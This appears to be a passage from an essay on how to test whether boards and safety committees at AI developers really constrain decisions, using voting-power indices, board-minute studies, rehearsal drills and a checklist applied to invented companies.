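The rules do not fully explain Orbán's hold on power. The allied opposition won only 26% of the vote in 2014, after a campaign that Scheppele herself calls virtually invisible, so Fidesz would probably have come first under any ordinary system. The rules made Orbán much harder to remove, but he eventually lost to Magyar, who had studied them and campaigned hard in the countryside, where by Scheppele's account a vote counted two or three times as much as in the cities.

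A company can look for checks that no longer constrain anyone by running one decision through all its rules at once, preferably at a difficult time, such as when a seat is empty and a deadline is close.

### Counting votes

Voting rules can be misleading even when they are public, because a holder's share of the votes may be very different from her power to change the result. The Banzhaf index, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, measures that power. It starts from a list of every group of voters large enough to pass a motion. A voter is critical to a group if the motion would fail without her. If voter *i* is critical to *c*ᵢ groups, her index is

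*c*ᵢ ÷ (the sum of *c* for all voters).

Suppose three stockholders, A, B and C, have 45, 30 and 25 votes.

| Group | Votes | Who is critical if 51 votes carry a motion | Who is critical if 75 votes carry it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 75 | A and B | A and B |
| A and C | 70 | A and C | The motion fails |
| B and C | 55 | B and C | The motion fails |
| A, B and C | 100 | Nobody | A and B |

If a motion needs 51 votes, each stockholder is critical to two groups, so each has an index of one-third. A has almost twice as many votes as C but no more power. If a motion needs 75 votes, A and B are still critical to two groups each and have an index of one-half each, while C is critical to none and has an index of zero. Nothing can pass without both A and B, so each holds a veto. C can never affect the result, even though it owns a quarter of the votes.

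If the rule required *more than* 75 votes, as in Myanmar, A and B together would fall just short, so C would have a veto too.

Unlike the Banzhaf index, a related measure by the sociologist James Coleman shows directly who has a veto. It divides the number of groups to which a voter is critical by the number of groups that can pass a motion, so a value of 1 always means a veto. For A, the value rises from 2 ÷ 4 to 2 ÷ 2 when the threshold goes from 51 to 75.

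The index also shows why a single neutral director can matter so much. Larch AI, the imaginary developer, has three directors for the founders, three for a trust and one whom both sides must accept. If each side's directors always vote together, any two of these three parties can carry a motion, so the seventh director has an index of one-third, the same as each group of three.

But if the seven directors vote independently, each has an index of one-seventh, so the answer depends on a guess about who votes together. The calculation also treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely, so it leaves out the advantage of whoever chooses the proposal and the possibility that someone will dismiss a director for voting the wrong way. It is most useful as a quick test whenever a company changes a voting threshold, issues shares or loses a director.

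### What the overseer has done

Outsiders can see a little of an overseer's behaviour, such as how long seats stay empty, who leaves, and what share of directors joined after the chief executive. Most of the useful evidence is private, and what a company publishes can be flattering, as METR found when it read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report.

It is important to know how much each veto or delay set the developer back, as well as how many there were. A two-week delay is no setback if the model was not ready anyway. The public does not know how much the two delays that OpenAI's SSC formally requested set the company back.

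Disagreement can also show up in who leaves. A reviewer can compare how long members stayed after objecting with how long the others stayed. It would be worrying if objectors tended to leave sooner over a period of several years, though a single departure could have many causes.

The most revealing test may be to compare when the overseer learned of an incident with when the decision that the incident should have affected was made. Outsiders cannot yet do this for the Hugging Face attack, because they do not know when the SSC heard about the warning signs. Not For Private Gain also calls on OpenAI to publish the committee's staff and funding figures, so that outsiders can track them from year to year. It also asks whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

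### What the minutes of eleven boards show

Companies almost never let researchers read their board minutes, but *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) uses minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the government had a large stake. They cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, from one year at each company between 2007 and 2009.

The boards disagreed with the chief executive, wholly or partly, only 2.5% of the time. On 99% of issues they had just one option to consider. But they asked for more information on 8% of issues and took the initiative on about as many. In 63% of meetings they disagreed, asked for more information or took the initiative at least once.

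The 2011 working paper *What Do Boards Really Do?* gives examples of disagreements that board votes did not show. At two companies, the board thought the chief executive's budget was far too high. One board demanded cuts and got a new budget. At the other company, the chief executive replied that he saw the board's interference as close to a vote of no confidence in him, and the directors approved his budget. Anyone who saw only the approval would have thought the directors were content with the budget.

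Two other boards approved expensive early retirement plans, but only one examined its plan first. That board asked who would be eligible and which professions the company would hire from, and waited until its next meeting for the answers. The other approved its plan almost immediately, after hearing a single total whose assumptions nobody explained.

The board never voted on one of the biggest decisions in the sample. After a company lost a major strategic partner, its chief executive chose a new one and presented the choice to the board as an update. Two meetings later, the directors approved the legal documents.

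The minutes also showed power that outsiders could not see. Four of the companies had replaced or were replacing their chief executive, and at least two of those departures looked voluntary but were not. In one case, results had become so bad that the chief executive stopped reporting them. Directors told him several times that he was not the right person. He found another job, and the public announcement thanked him for his contribution.

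The study covers only eleven companies in one small country. Ministers appointed the directors, who earned at most $350 per meeting, and reappointment did not depend on their performance or the company's. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with stronger financial incentives to be more active. The minutes also leave out private conversations. The study measures what ordinary boards do, so a 2.5% rate of disagreement does not show that a board is healthy.

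The figures give a rough idea of how long a safety board can go without rejecting anything before that becomes a concern. If a board would reject 2.5% of proposals, wholly or partly, it would still have a 60% chance of fully approving 20 in a row (0.975²⁰). The chance of an unbroken run falls below 5% only after about 120 proposals, or about 12 years for a developer with ten major releases a year.

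Questions are much more informative than vetoes. The Israeli boards disagreed, asked for information or took an initiative on 19.2% of all issues. If the issues were independent, a board that active would have only a 1.4% chance of doing none of these on 20 issues in a row. The true chance is somewhat higher, because boards tend to be active on several issues at once when something troubles them. Even so, a reviewer who can see the minutes should count the questions before the vetoes.

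### Rehearsing the use of a power

A company can test a check directly by asking the overseer to use its power in a drill. For example, a safety committee could order a halt to an imaginary release on a Friday evening. Staff would carry out the order up to the last harmless step, while an observer records everyone who has to cooperate and how long each person takes.

The list might include an engineer who has the only credentials for stopping the release, a lawyer who has to confirm that the order is valid, and a cloud provider that already has a copy of the model. Anyone on this list who is missing from the analysis of the documents may have a hidden veto.

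A board can also rehearse dismissing the chief executive, though announcing such a drill would cause alarm. Rehearsing for the chief executive's sudden illness would be less provocative, and the board would still have to appoint a replacement, transfer access to the company's systems and reassure suppliers. But it would not learn what happens when the chief executive fights back, which was the hard part for OpenAI's directors in 2023. They would have needed to consider separately whether their interim chief executive would stay on their side and what Microsoft might offer the staff.

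OpenAI has promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building artificial general intelligence, and to help it instead. Not For Private Gain has asked what the company has done to prepare for this. A rehearsal would be useful because it would show who decides that a rival is close enough, and which investors or suppliers would have to agree before OpenAI could lend the rival computing power.

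American bank regulators do something similar on paper. After the 2008 financial crisis, the largest banks had to write plans for their own orderly failure. Reviewing these plans lets regulators find gaps before a bank fails. In 2016 they rejected the plans of five banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, as not credible.

A drill is better at revealing that a check has failed than at proving that it works. If nobody can find the credentials, something is broken, but even after a smooth drill the supplier might still refuse a real halt that would cost it money. The committee can make the test harder by actually delaying a minor release for two days, because people who resent that small loss will probably resist a larger one.

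### How to interpret a veto that nobody uses

If an overseer has approved everything for three years, managers may fear it, ignore it or simply agree with it, as with Anthropic's trust.

Suppose managers start with 20 plans, five of which the overseer would dislike. If the managers fear the veto, they drop those five and the overseer approves the other 15. If the veto is worthless, the overseer approves all 20, perhaps after objecting to some. Neither case produces a veto, so a reviewer has to find out what happened to the five plans the overseer would dislike.

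| | Early plans | Changes before the formal proposal | Overseer's private opinion of what went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers fear the veto | Some would provoke a veto | They drop or change those plans | Acceptable |
| The veto is worthless | Some would provoke a veto | They leave them as they are | Unhappy, or uninformed |
| Both sides agree | None would provoke a veto | They have no reason to change anything | Acceptable |

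Early drafts and internal messages are therefore better evidence than the formal record. If someone writes that "the committee will never accept this" and the plan then changes, that is a good sign that the committee still constrains decisions. Such evidence can take years to come out. Ben & Jerry's board says it saved a Vermont factory in 2008, but the public heard about it only after the board and Unilever had fallen out.

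A reviewer can also privately ask the overseer's members which approved plans they would have stopped if they could have objected without losing anything. If they name several, the check is probably weak, although they might have been saving their influence for something more important. If they name none, the reviewer can look at the drafts to see whether managers feared the members or agreed with them.

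Vacancies provide a natural experiment. If managers start proposing riskier plans as soon as a strict overseer leaves, she was probably restraining them. If nothing changes, either she had no effect or nobody wanted to do anything she would have opposed. The test is imperfect because technology and competition change at the same time.

If both sides have always agreed, outsiders cannot tell from the record whether the veto would work. A rehearsal can reveal practical obstacles, but otherwise outsiders can only wait for a real dispute, which may not come until the company has a new chief executive.

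### A checklist, tried on an invented developer

Tarn AI is an imaginary developer whose founders have a majority on its board. Three of the directors form a safety committee, under these rules:

- The committee can halt a release if at least two members vote to do so.
- It has ten days to act after it receives the safety report. If it does nothing, the release may go ahead.
- Management decides when to send the report.
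- The full board fills vacancies on the committee.

Each rule is reasonable. Requiring two votes keeps one eccentric member from stopping the company, and the deadline prevents endless delay. Managers know best when the tests are complete, and boards normally choose their own committees.

Suppose one member resigns and the board is slow to replace her. A halt now needs both remaining members, so whichever is closer to management can block it alone. If either member is out of reach for ten days, the committee cannot order a halt, and management can send its report then. The release would go ahead without anyone overruling the committee.

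A reviewer with good access might find the following.

| Test | Finding at Tarn | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Trace a release through all the rules | Silence counts as approval, and the founders can leave a seat empty | The board may usually fill seats within days |
| Count votes with a seat empty | Either remaining member can prevent a halt | The two may have the same views on safety |
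| Count vetoes and delays | None in 24 releases | A board that rejects 2.5% of proposals has a 54% chance of this record |
| Count questions | The committee asked for more evidence on three releases | The questions may have been easy ones |
| Compare dates | Monitoring failed in March, a release followed in April, and the committee heard about the failure in May | Managers may not have known in April either |
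| Look at departures | The member who resigned had objected in writing four months earlier | She may have found a better job |
| Rehearse a halt | It took 31 hours, because one engineer had the only credentials | It was a holiday weekend |

The trace results are the most serious, because the gap exists regardless of anyone's motives. The dates are the next most serious, because if managers knew about the monitoring failure in April and did not tell the committee, they took away its chance to object. The lack of vetoes is close to worthless as evidence.

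Counting warning signs is a poor way to judge whether a check is empty. Suppose each of the seven tests gives a warning for 15% of sound checks and 50% of empty ones, and that the tests are independent. If a reviewer called a check empty after one warning, they would misjudge 68% of the sound ones. Requiring three warnings would reduce this to 7%, but would miss 23% of the empty ones. In practice the tests aren't independent, since one resignation at Tarn affects several rows of the table. A count also gives a decisive flaw in the rules the same weight as a delay over a weekend.

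The checklist also misses some problems. An investor might have an unpublished right to block the dismissal of Tarn's chief executive, and tracing releases would not reveal it. The committee reviews only releases, so it would never examine a dangerous model that Tarn used only internally.

The hardest case to detect is one where the founders chose committee members because those people would never want to halt anything. Every seat would be full, nobody would resign in protest, and any rehearsal of a halt would go perfectly. To notice the problem, a reviewer would need to know who else the founders considered and why they rejected those candidates.
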